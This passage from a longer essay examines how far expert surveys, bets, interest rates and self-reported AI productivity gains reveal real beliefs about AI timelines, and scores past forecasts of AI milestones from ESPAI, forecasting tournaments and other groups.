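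Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen, is the usual explanation for wording effects. Both ESPAI wordings show respondents numbers, but they also set different tasks, so the gap between the results can't show how much of the effect is anchoring. A cleaner test would keep the task the same and change only the numbers. Half the respondents would give probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years, the other half for 20, 40 and 80, and the analyst would compare the two groups' answers for 20 and 40. No one appears to have published such a test for a timeline survey. Even a clear result would not show which set of numbers elicits respondents' real views, or whether they have any.

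### Reputation, employers and colleagues

Other explanations assume that experts hold one view but have reasons to state another. The most familiar reason is concern for reputation. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Funders cut back sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after results fell short of promises. A researcher who remembers those episodes has a reason to add a few years to any date given in public. But in a workplace where everyone expects AGI soon, a late date may be more embarrassing. A forecaster therefore can't correct for reputation by moving every expert's date earlier. Concern for reputation should also be weaker in ESPAI, which publishes its answers without names, than in an interview or a conference talk.

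Companies have reason to overstate AI progress to attract investors and staff, and to understate it to reassure regulators and the public. In February 2026, Anthropic cited a staff survey in arguing that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but based on other evidence. Nine months later, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). A company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, so the filing deserves more weight than a speech.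 But lawyers encourage companies to disclose every risk they might later face, so "may imminently meet" isn't necessarily anyone's best guess.

Experts may also give the answer they can defend instead of the one they would bet on. Someone whose hunch is 2031 may tell a journalist "the 2040s" because the only source they can cite is a survey median of 2047. Something similar happened with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was accurate and easy to defend, but a reader who knew only that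 the factor was below two could easily have guessed 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The influence of colleagues' opinions is harder to classify. A researcher who adopts the date that everyone in the lab repeats may sincerely hold it as an all-things-considered belief, but the answer adds little to what the colleagues have already said. Surveys rarely ask respondents to separate their own view from the view they hold after listening to others. The evidence that researchers copy one another's dates is weak. In one of Zhang and colleagues' models, researchers with first degrees from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with first degrees from North America. That might reflect opinions shared within a community, but it could equally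 reflect differences in training. The effect was no longer significant in the model that also accounted for question wording.

### What the direct tests show

The best test of reputational pressure would be to ask the same researchers for a date twice, once anonymously and once under their own names. No published study of AI timelines appears to have done this. Comparing anonymous survey medians with the dates well-known researchers give in public cannot replace this test, because people who volunteer a public date are unlikely to be typical. The two versions of Anthropic's report come closer to such a test, but they concern one company's estimate of its current speed, and the company wrote the private version knowing an outside evaluator would read it.

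Asking the same people again can show whether their views are stable. Zhang and colleagues recontacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 ESPAI and could match 49 to their earlier answers. These 49 got the original HLMI definition and wording. Over a little more than three years, their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that opinions were unstable. The group's forecast could have moved because most people added about fourteen years or because large individual changes in both directions failed to cancel.

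When the same people are surveyed years apart, it is hard to tell whether their answers changed because they learned something or because the answers were unstable. The field changed a great deal between 2016 and 2019, and the 2019 survey's newly contacted researchers expected an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, while the 2016 respondents had said 2059. If the panel members had also become more optimistic about such milestones, their later date for HLMI would be hard to explain as a response to evidence. Most LEAP participants stayed close to their first answer when asked again about AI's effect on society, which suggests more stability, although a ten-level scale hides small changes and the question was not about a date. It would be better to repeat the timeline question after two or three weeks, when little in the field has changed. If individual answers still moved by a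 decade, the forecaster would know that much of the spread between respondents is noise.

### Linked questions, trade-offs and bets

A forecaster who can question experts directly has several ways to get closer to what they believe. The easiest is to ask for a probability directly and also calculate it from the expert's other answers. Suppose an expert gives a 60% chance that AC arrives by the end of 2030 and, if it does, a 50% chance that TED-AI also arrives by then. Since TED-AI entails AC, those answers imply a 30% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2030. If the expert says 10% when asked directly, they have to revise at least one of the three numbers. Which one they revise, and why, is often more informative than the original answers.

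Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster behind the biological-anchors report, told 80,000 Hours about a public panel in New York where seven or eight of the ten panelists raised their hands to say AGI was more likely than not by 2030. Eight of the ten then said they expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. The two answers can be consistent, since AGI could arrive in 2030 and take years to spread, or a panelist could have meant something much weaker than a machine able to do most jobs. But a panelist who pictured AI outperforming people at nearly all work by 2030 would have needed an unusual view of the labor market to expect a net gain in jobs. Some panelists had probably not connected the 2030 date to anything they expected to see.

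Checking for consistency has limits, because an expert can be consistently wrong or can notice that two questions are linked and adjust one answer to fit the other. Trade-off questions avoid some of these problems by asking what a person would give up, which is often easier to judge than an abstract quantity. The definition of AC already uses a trade-off, namely whether a company would rather lose its human software engineers or its coding AI. For a date, the forecaster can offer a choice between two imaginary prizes. Both pay $1,000 at the end of 2030, so impatience affects them equally. One pays if AC exists by then, and the other pays if a ball drawn from a bag of 100 is red. The forecaster then varies the number of red balls. If the expert prefers the bag when it holds 50 red balls and the AC prize when it holds 30, the expert's probability that AC will exist by the end of 2030 is between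 30% and 50%.

Real bets add a penalty for posturing, but their odds need careful reading. Someone who stakes $100 to win $150 if AGI arrives by 2030 should think the chance is above 40%, since

100 / (100 + 150) = 40%.

Bets on more distant dates usually pay the believer first, because the believer may expect money to matter less once AGI exists. Suppose a skeptic hands over $100 now and the believer repays $200 in ten years if AGI has not arrived. Invested at 5%, the $100 grows to $163, so the believer comes out ahead on average if the chance of having to repay is below 163/200, or about 81%. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by then at 19% or more can therefore expect to profit, whereas without interest the threshold would be 50%. Accepting the bet is even weaker evidence of the believer's forecast if they need cash now or doubt that the skeptic will ever collect. A few researchers have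 made public bets about AI, but no study appears to have compared a broad sample of experts' survey answers with the odds they would accept.

### Saving and interest rates

People also reveal something about their expectations by how they save. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish built an argument on this in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. Someone who expects AI to make everyone much richer has less reason to save, because an extra dollar will be worth less to a rich person than it is today. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has less reason to save too. If enough investors held either belief, they would save less and borrow more, and long-term interest rates would rise. A standard formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) makes the point:

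*r* = *d* + *γg* + *h*,

where *d* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *γ* is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and *h* is the yearly risk of extinction. With *d* at 1%, *γ* at 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. Growth of 10% would raise it to 11%, and a 2% yearly risk of extinction would raise it from 3% to 5%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in 2023 that long-term real rates were too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI of either kind within the next few decades.

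The test is weaker for moderate probabilities than these figures suggest. With the same values, a bond paying $1 in thirty years is worth about 41 cents today if growth stays at 2%. If growth jumps to 10% after ten years, the bond is worth about 8 cents. An investor who gives the jump a 30% chance would value the bond at

0.7 × 41 + 0.3 × 8 ≈ 31 cents,

which corresponds to a real rate of 3.9%, not much above the 3% of an investor who rules the jump out. A bond is worth most in the futures where people still need the money, so those futures dominate its price. Government borrowing and central banks can easily move long-term rates by the same 0.9 points.

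Some critics argue that expecting transformative AI could even lower interest rates. A worker who expects AI to drive down wages while owners of capital grow rich has good reason to save more now, which would push rates down. Heavy borrowing to build data centers could also raise rates, even if lenders expect AI to be a profitable product rather than a transformative one. AI researchers own a tiny share of the world's bonds, and most investors may never have considered when transformative AI will arrive. A trader with better information could bet on higher rates and profit before AGI arrives, because bond prices would fall as soon as other investors came to agree, but the trader might have to hold a losing position for years first. Market rates are therefore some evidence of what investors expect, but very little evidence of what experts expect.

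An expert's own finances would be better evidence of what they believe. If many researchers who say "AGI by 2030" had stopped paying into their pensions, we would have more reason to think they believe that date. If they were still paying in, that would be weaker evidence of doubt than it seems, because someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before they retire still needs a pension in case it doesn't.

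### Self-reported uplift as a test case

Nobody can yet check a forecast date for HLMI, but we can compare researchers' reports of uplift, or how much AI speeds up their work today, with other evidence. Uplift is also a direct input to timeline models such as the AI Futures Project's.

Anthropic's staff have reported larger and larger estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. A LessWrong discussion started by wunan cites an early median of 2x among heavy users, with a mean above 3x. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a median of 4x from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees. By October 2026 the figure had reached about 12x, based on informal Slack polls in which employees picked an emoji to show how many times faster the newest model made them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes these polls and treats them as very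 loose evidence.

OpenAI researchers answered a trade-off question instead. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier AI rather than go back to the older GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026, as reported in Tadepalli, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). Tadepalli converts both answers to a speed-up of about 1.3x per researcher.

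The conversion needs a model of how people and computing power combine to produce research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, quotes a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If frontier AI makes each researcher *s* times faster, it multiplies labor by *s*. A team that would accept 30% less compute to keep the AI is saying that the gain and the loss cancel:

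*s*^0.55 × 0.7^0.45 = 1, so *s* = 0.7^(−0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.34.

The headcount answer needs one more assumption, because people working in parallel duplicate effort and wait for one another. Tadepalli's figures fit a rule in which effective labor grows with the square root of headcount. Under that rule, a team that loses 40% of its members keeps √0.6 of its effective labor, so *s* = 1/√0.6, or about 1.29. The two answers agree closely, which is mildly reassuring about both the researchers' consistency and the formula.

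Running the same formula in the other direction shows what the larger self-reports would imply:

| Speed-up per researcher | Compute worth giving up | Headcount worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 27% | 41% |
| 7x | 91% | 98% |
| 12x | 95% | over 99% |

According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Tadepalli had earlier used the 7x figure to help explain METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous rate. Tadepalli stopped believing the figure after working out that it meant preferring the AI to 98% of the research staff, and suspects that Anthropic's researchers would not choose the AI over those staff if asked.

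The gap between 12x and 1.3x is real but smaller than it looks. OpenAI's researchers compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2, while respondents to the Anthropic polls seem to have compared it with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made its users twice as fast, a further 1.3x would bring the total to 2.6x. The formula adds some uncertainty too, since without the square root on headcount, the 40% answer would imply 1.7x. But no plausible choice of weights explains the whole gap. To get 12x from a willingness to lose 30% of compute, the formula would have to give compute about 87% of the weight and labor 13%.

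The staff of the two companies may also differ. Anthropic's researchers could have better internal models or more work that suits those models, and a researcher answering for a whole team may think differently from one describing their own week. So the comparison doesn't prove that the trade-off question corrected an exaggeration. Asking the same people both questions, in random order, would show how much of the difference is due to the wording. Neither company appears to have done this.

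People who report their speed-up from AI as a multiple are likely to overstate it. Tadepalli wrote a review in eight hours that would have taken a full working week without AI, a fivefold speed-up. If the other 32 hours of that week went no faster than before, the week's work would have taken 72 hours without AI instead of 40, so the overall speed-up was 1.8x. A person asked for a single number is likely to remember the review and forget the other 32 hours. Tadepalli also suspects that the unit matters, and that people who say "12x" would hesitate to say "1,100% more productive", which would be easy to test. When people answer with Slack reactions, they can also see who has already answered and how, which may influence their own answers.

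Another reason is that people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but the dashboard might barely improve the project. METR asked about value in three ways, including how long equally valuable work would take without AI and how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to replace them. The answers were only moderately correlated, and two questions that METR had designed to give matching results gave different ones.

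METR found other reasons to doubt the reported gains. It examined the seven respondents who had claimed a value gain of at least 10x on two or more questions. Two of them had public work available, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, and knowing about past overestimates may have made them either more accurate or too cautious. The median respondent was willing to give up 29% of salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this broadly consistent with the reported gains but weak evidence for them, partly because employers receive most of the extra value. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

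Experiments can check such reports against measured times. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on their own projects and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, as METR (2026) restates the result. The developers had no obvious motive to mislead anyone, so their mistake seems sincere. A trade-off question would not have revealed the error, because people who think a tool makes them faster will also give something up to keep it.

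METR started a follow-up in August 2025, but developers undermined it by avoiding work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and others declined to take part. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, also made refusals more likely. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the original developers who returned and 4% less among new recruits, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, since the tasks AI would have sped up most were missing. The refusals are fairly strong evidence that the developers believed in the benefit, since they gave up paid work, but the original 2025 result shows that such a belief can be mistaken.

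METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids most of the refusals by giving everyone an AI. Each participant in this pilot had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8x. Like OpenAI's question, the pilot measures the gain over an older model. It also covers only one task, which has an easily measured goal.

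Output records are another check that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa estimated the effect on research as a whole. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and nothing else has sped up, eight times the code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. More verbose code and code of little value lower the figure, while any help with non-coding work raises it. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, compared with the 4x that staff had reported in March, though others at METR disagree with Kwa's modeling.

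*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that much of the gain is real. The study followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. It also found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their AI agents produced. Because people must still check the work, they will not finish twelve times as much even if they can start twelve times as much.

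A forecaster whose model takes uplift as an input should therefore not enter 12x as a measurement. A sensible approach is to run the model with a total uplift of around 2.5x, then with lower and higher values, to see how far the date moves. As with changes between surveys, the growth in self-reported uplift could be more reliable than its level, provided that staff always overstate by the same factor. Going from 4x in March to 12x in October implies a doubling every 4.4 months, which is between the 3.5 months that the AI Futures Project drew from Anthropic's survey data and the five months that Kokotajlo chose. But the March poll was about output and the October polls were about speed, and nobody has shown that the same people answered both, so the overstatement may well have grown too.

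## How accurate expert forecasts of AI progress have been

Sincere experts can still be wrong, so how much weight a survey deserves depends partly on how well similar people have forecast AI before. Nobody can score a 2047 date for HLMI yet, but survey respondents and tournament forecasters have also predicted dozens of nearer events. Enough of those have now happened, or failed to happen on time, to show some patterns.

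### Scoring a forecast that has a date

The easiest forecast to score is a probability that something will happen by a fixed date. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 30% forecast scores 0.7² = 0.49 if the event happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because events with a 30% chance do happen. Scorers therefore average over many questions.

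Scorers can check forecasts that give dates by counting how many milestones arrive before those dates. If forecasters are well calibrated, about half of the milestones arrive before their median dates, and about 80% arrive between the dates by which forecasters gave them a 10% and a 90% chance of arriving.

A forecast with a distant median is harder to test. Respondents to the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2025, according to Grace and colleagues, and 2025 ended without it. Their forecast gave that outcome a 90% probability, while a skeptic who gave HLMI a 1% chance would have given it 99%. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so the result barely favors the skeptic. Nearer milestones, such as a robot folding laundry, are a better test of the respondents, provided that they forecast HLMI in much the same way.

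Some predictions are too poorly defined to score. The last of the October 2026 predictions in the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that it comes with no definition. Even well-defined predictions leave the grader some freedom. The report graded its ten predictions from the year before as two hits, five partial hits and three misses, a success rate of 20% or 70% depending on whether partial hits count.

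### ESPAI's task milestones

ESPAI asks about specific tasks as well as HLMI. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander graded the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey about seven years later. He found that AI had achieved six earlier than the median date and that six were late (eight in his table if misses of half a year count). Respondents had predicted that AI would write high school history essays in 2023, which was exactly right. AI had missed the 90% date for only one task, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

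The 2022 survey asked mostly new respondents the same questions, and their forecasts look much less accurate. AI achieved nine tasks earlier than the median forecast date and none later. Eight of the nine came before the date by which respondents had given them a 10% chance of happening.

The lack of late arrivals is not evidence of bias, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 and Alexander was writing in 2023, so no task could have been late yet. The eight tasks that arrived before their 10% dates are better evidence. Out of 32 tasks, a well-calibrated group should eventually see about three arrive that early, and the chance of eight or more would be about 1% if the tasks were independent. They weren't independent, because ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the nine early arrivals. It came out three months after the survey, and respondents had expected those five tasks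 to take between four and ten years. Three more of the nine, including poker at the level of a World Series champion, had already happened before the survey began, so respondents' errors on those were about what AI could already do.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a task of that difficulty, whatever the year of the survey. Over the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the typical task moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to fixed dates, and it would have moved six years if they had always given the same number of years. The good result for 2016 may therefore be partly luck, since "about seven years away" happened to be right for school essays in 2016 but was badly wrong in 2022. Respondents in 2022 were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks, with a correlation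 of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

The 2016 survey's record has also got worse since Alexander graded it. AI had proved theorems worthy of top mathematics journals by 2026, whereas the 2016 respondents predicted this for 2066 and the 2022 respondents for 2037.

### The 2022 tournament and the 2025 AI Digest survey

Forecasting tournaments attract people who are more practiced at prediction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts over four months. The design rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives dates for a single system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming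 problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game:

| Group | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| Experts | 2046 | 2029–2097 |

It is too early to say which group was closer. A qualifying system in 2031, for example, would fall outside the superforecasters' interval and inside the experts'. Only 32 to 34 superforecasters and about two dozen experts answered. On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The specialists in AI gave 9%, but there were only five of them.

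The AI Digest survey for 2025 was designed to produce results quickly. Around the start of that year, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of it. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior AI professionals, recruited through X and a newsletter, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts for five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
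|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. Before many people had answered, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top score to 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-bench Verified. This made those two questions easier for people who answered later.

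The same forecasters did worse on questions outside benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of that error came from the survey, which gave a starting value of $4.7 billion based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given nearly $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated starting value therefore accounts for almost half of the error, measured as a ratio, and the rest came from revenue growing faster than the median forecast implied.

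By contrast, forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three related questions about one company are weak evidence of their accuracy.

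### LEAP's short-range questions

LEAP's panelists have been consistently too cautious about benchmarks. In Wave 8, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest time horizon at 80% success that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Measured in doublings, that was nearly nine tenths of the growth experts had expected over more than eight months. Because the record can't fall, the experts' forecast would have been right only if progress had almost stopped for the rest of the year.

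The panel's next forecast looks doubtful for the same reason. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Growing from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, so the experts' date implies one doubling about every three years.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, LEAP panelist Todd (2026) compares the predictions of several groups of forecasters with what happened over 18 months. In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was also well above average, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

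The AI Digest forecasters predicted FrontierMath almost perfectly, more than six months before Todd gave a lower figure for a later date. Their newsletter audience expected fast progress, and progress in 2025 was fast, so they may have been better informed or just had the right bias for that year. Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. First, Todd was unsure whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and so forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new. The second reason was thinking in percentage points. On a benchmark that improves by a steady factor, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects two more points next year will forecast far too low a score.

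### The forecast for an unsolved mathematics problem

The largest recorded miss was in mathematics. According to Todd, the median forecast in the December 2024 ESPAI was that AI would solve an unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. These are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI's models solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

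Whether this counts as the same event depends on the wording. Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey (ESPAI), where the forecast was 27 years, described an AI that receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems and must "solve one without more input from humans". *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* (Metz) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in that time. People set the agents to work, but the survey's wording also has a person supply the problems. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett) reports that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. That matters less for ESPAI, which gave the Millennium problems as examples and didn't require winning a prize. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder,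 2026) discusses the Riemann hypothesis, which fits the survey's wording less clearly because Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, solved it in November by working with Claude.

ESPAI respondents also forecast when a task will be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. By that definition, the milestone may have been reached as early as September 2025, which would make the error in the 2054 forecast slightly larger.

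A miss of 28 years sounds decisive, but the respondents' surprise depends on the probability they gave to an early solution. If someone's median is 30 years away and the yearly chance is constant, the chance of a solution within the first 21 months is

1 − 0.5^(1.75/30) ≈ 4%.

The 2023 survey asked about 39 tasks. If each had a 4% chance of arriving that early, one or two would do so on average, and those are the ones people would write about. The mathematics result is strong evidence that respondents misjudged mathematics, but weaker evidence that they misjudge AI in general.

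Other forecasters came closer. In mid-2025, traders on a small play-money market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave a 55% chance that this would happen between 2025 and 2029. On isinlor's Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), 230 people gave a 38% chance that it would. The median forecast of 17 people on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, but that question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which can add years.

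LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave 81% and the most pessimistic quarter 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Those answers now have Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.49. Todd, who was more bullish than most on benchmarks, had given only 7% for December 2027, partly out of doubt that success on problems with known answers would carry over to new ones. That doubt had some support. Shortly before the Navier–Stokes proof, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that AI had not solved any problem in the two hardest categories that Epoch AI tracks.

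### Which groups have done best

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, that AI experts were also too slow but did better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The results support most of this, though three of the five groups below have also made clear errors in the other direction:

| Group | Expected too little | Expected too much |
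|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers | An open mathematics problem in 2054; solved in 2026 | Angry Birds by 2020; not achieved by 2023 |
| LEAP superforecasters | $90 billion of annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026; $100 billion by July | No clear case yet |
| AI Digest forecasters | Revenue and Cybench | SWE-bench Verified and public concern |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | $38 billion of annualized revenue at the top AI company in September 2026; about $65 billion | Overall pace; actual progress was 70–90% as fast |
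| Company leaders | No clear case yet | AI writing 90% of code by 2025 |

Superforecasters don't always expect slower AI progress than experts do. They did in the 2022 tournament, but in LEAP's Wave 8 they forecast a longer time horizon for the end of 2026 than experts did, and earlier dates for both an eight-hour horizon and AGI. Good general forecasters also seem to do worse on AI than on other subjects. In a comparison that Alexander cites, Metaculus forecasts beat a simple statistical baseline by 0.88 points on 56 AI questions and by 1.25 points on all 1,373 questions, though the AI questions may just have been harder.

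*AI 2027* is a single story, not a set of median forecasts, so comparing it with events needs some care. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in it that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were later. Events running at 70–90% of the story's speed are therefore quite close to what they believed. Two of them also did well in the AI Digest survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists Thomas Larsen as 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo as 41st out of 413, and their colleague Jonas Vollmer, who is not an author of the scenario, as 10th. Each did worst on a benchmark where they had expected too much progress. The list includes only staff who agreed to be named, so it could overstate how well the organization's staff did.

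Company leaders have a worse reputation for forecasting than Todd's verdict suggests. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and judged only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four it judged wrong were that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The site deliberately picks the "loudest" predictions, and bold ones are more likely to fail. It also marks a prediction wrong whether the event comes six months late or never. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18, so a leader that accurate would still miss many deadlines.

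Predictions about AI adoption have erred in both directions. Claims that AI would replace a whole profession were premature, while LEAP forecast that 4% of work tasks would be AI-assisted by the end of 2025 and the actual figure was 5.7%.

### Whether benchmark errors carry over to AGI dates

If experts underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, that is some evidence, though not proof, that their AGI dates are also too late. Someone who underestimates investment, or who expects a fast trend to revert to a slower one, will probably make the same mistake in both forecasts.

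But an AGI date also depends on how high benchmark scores must go before AI can do everything else, and forecasters may learn that this threshold is higher than they thought, which would push the date back. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI requires ten more doublings of the time horizon, at one doubling a year. If the horizon instead doubles every eight months, the wait falls from ten years to less than seven. But if AI with those longer horizons is also less useful than the forecaster assumed, and AGI now seems to need 15 doublings, the wait is ten years again.

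The AI Digest survey gives the most direct evidence on whether accurate forecasters have shorter timelines. People who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later, and the later group did very slightly better. Epoch AI explains that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. The AI Futures Project notes that forecasters with a median of 2030 for HLMI were about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that 2030 is on track. Forecasters with later dates were also about right, so the same reasoning would support their dates too.

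Forecasters' errors on broader outcomes also don't consistently match their errors on benchmarks. The AI Digest group was right about most benchmarks but underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. LEAP's panelists underestimated benchmark results and AI-assisted work, but according to Todd, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Revenue is the best evidence for moving AGI forecasts earlier, because customers pay for useful work and nearly every group underestimated revenue.

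There are also fewer independent results than there seem to be. When *n* questions have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. Five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 1.2. Having 421 forecasters doesn't help, because they all faced the same year of AI progress. Todd reports five formal forecasts, three inside the stated interval and two outside, with both misses too slow. Even if Todd had no bias, two misses would fall on the same side half the time.

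### Turning a record into a correction

A forecaster who still wants to correct a survey for past errors can compare how long milestones took with how long respondents expected them to take. The most common mistake is to use only the milestones that have already happened. Take an invented survey with ten milestones, each with a median of four years, that someone checks after two years. Three have arrived, after 1, 1.6 and 2 years. Their average wait was 1.5 years, so it looks as if everything comes in less than half the expected time. But the other seven have each gone two years without arriving. Altogether there were

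1 + 1.6 + 2 + (7 × 2) = 18.6

milestone-years of waiting and three arrivals, or 0.16 arrivals a year. At a constant rate, that gives a median wait of ln 2 / 0.16, or about 4.3 years. The respondents were about right.

Even a correction calculated properly should be applied only in part, since it comes from a few related questions and may not carry over to AGI. One way to do this is

corrected wait = stated wait × *f*^*w*,

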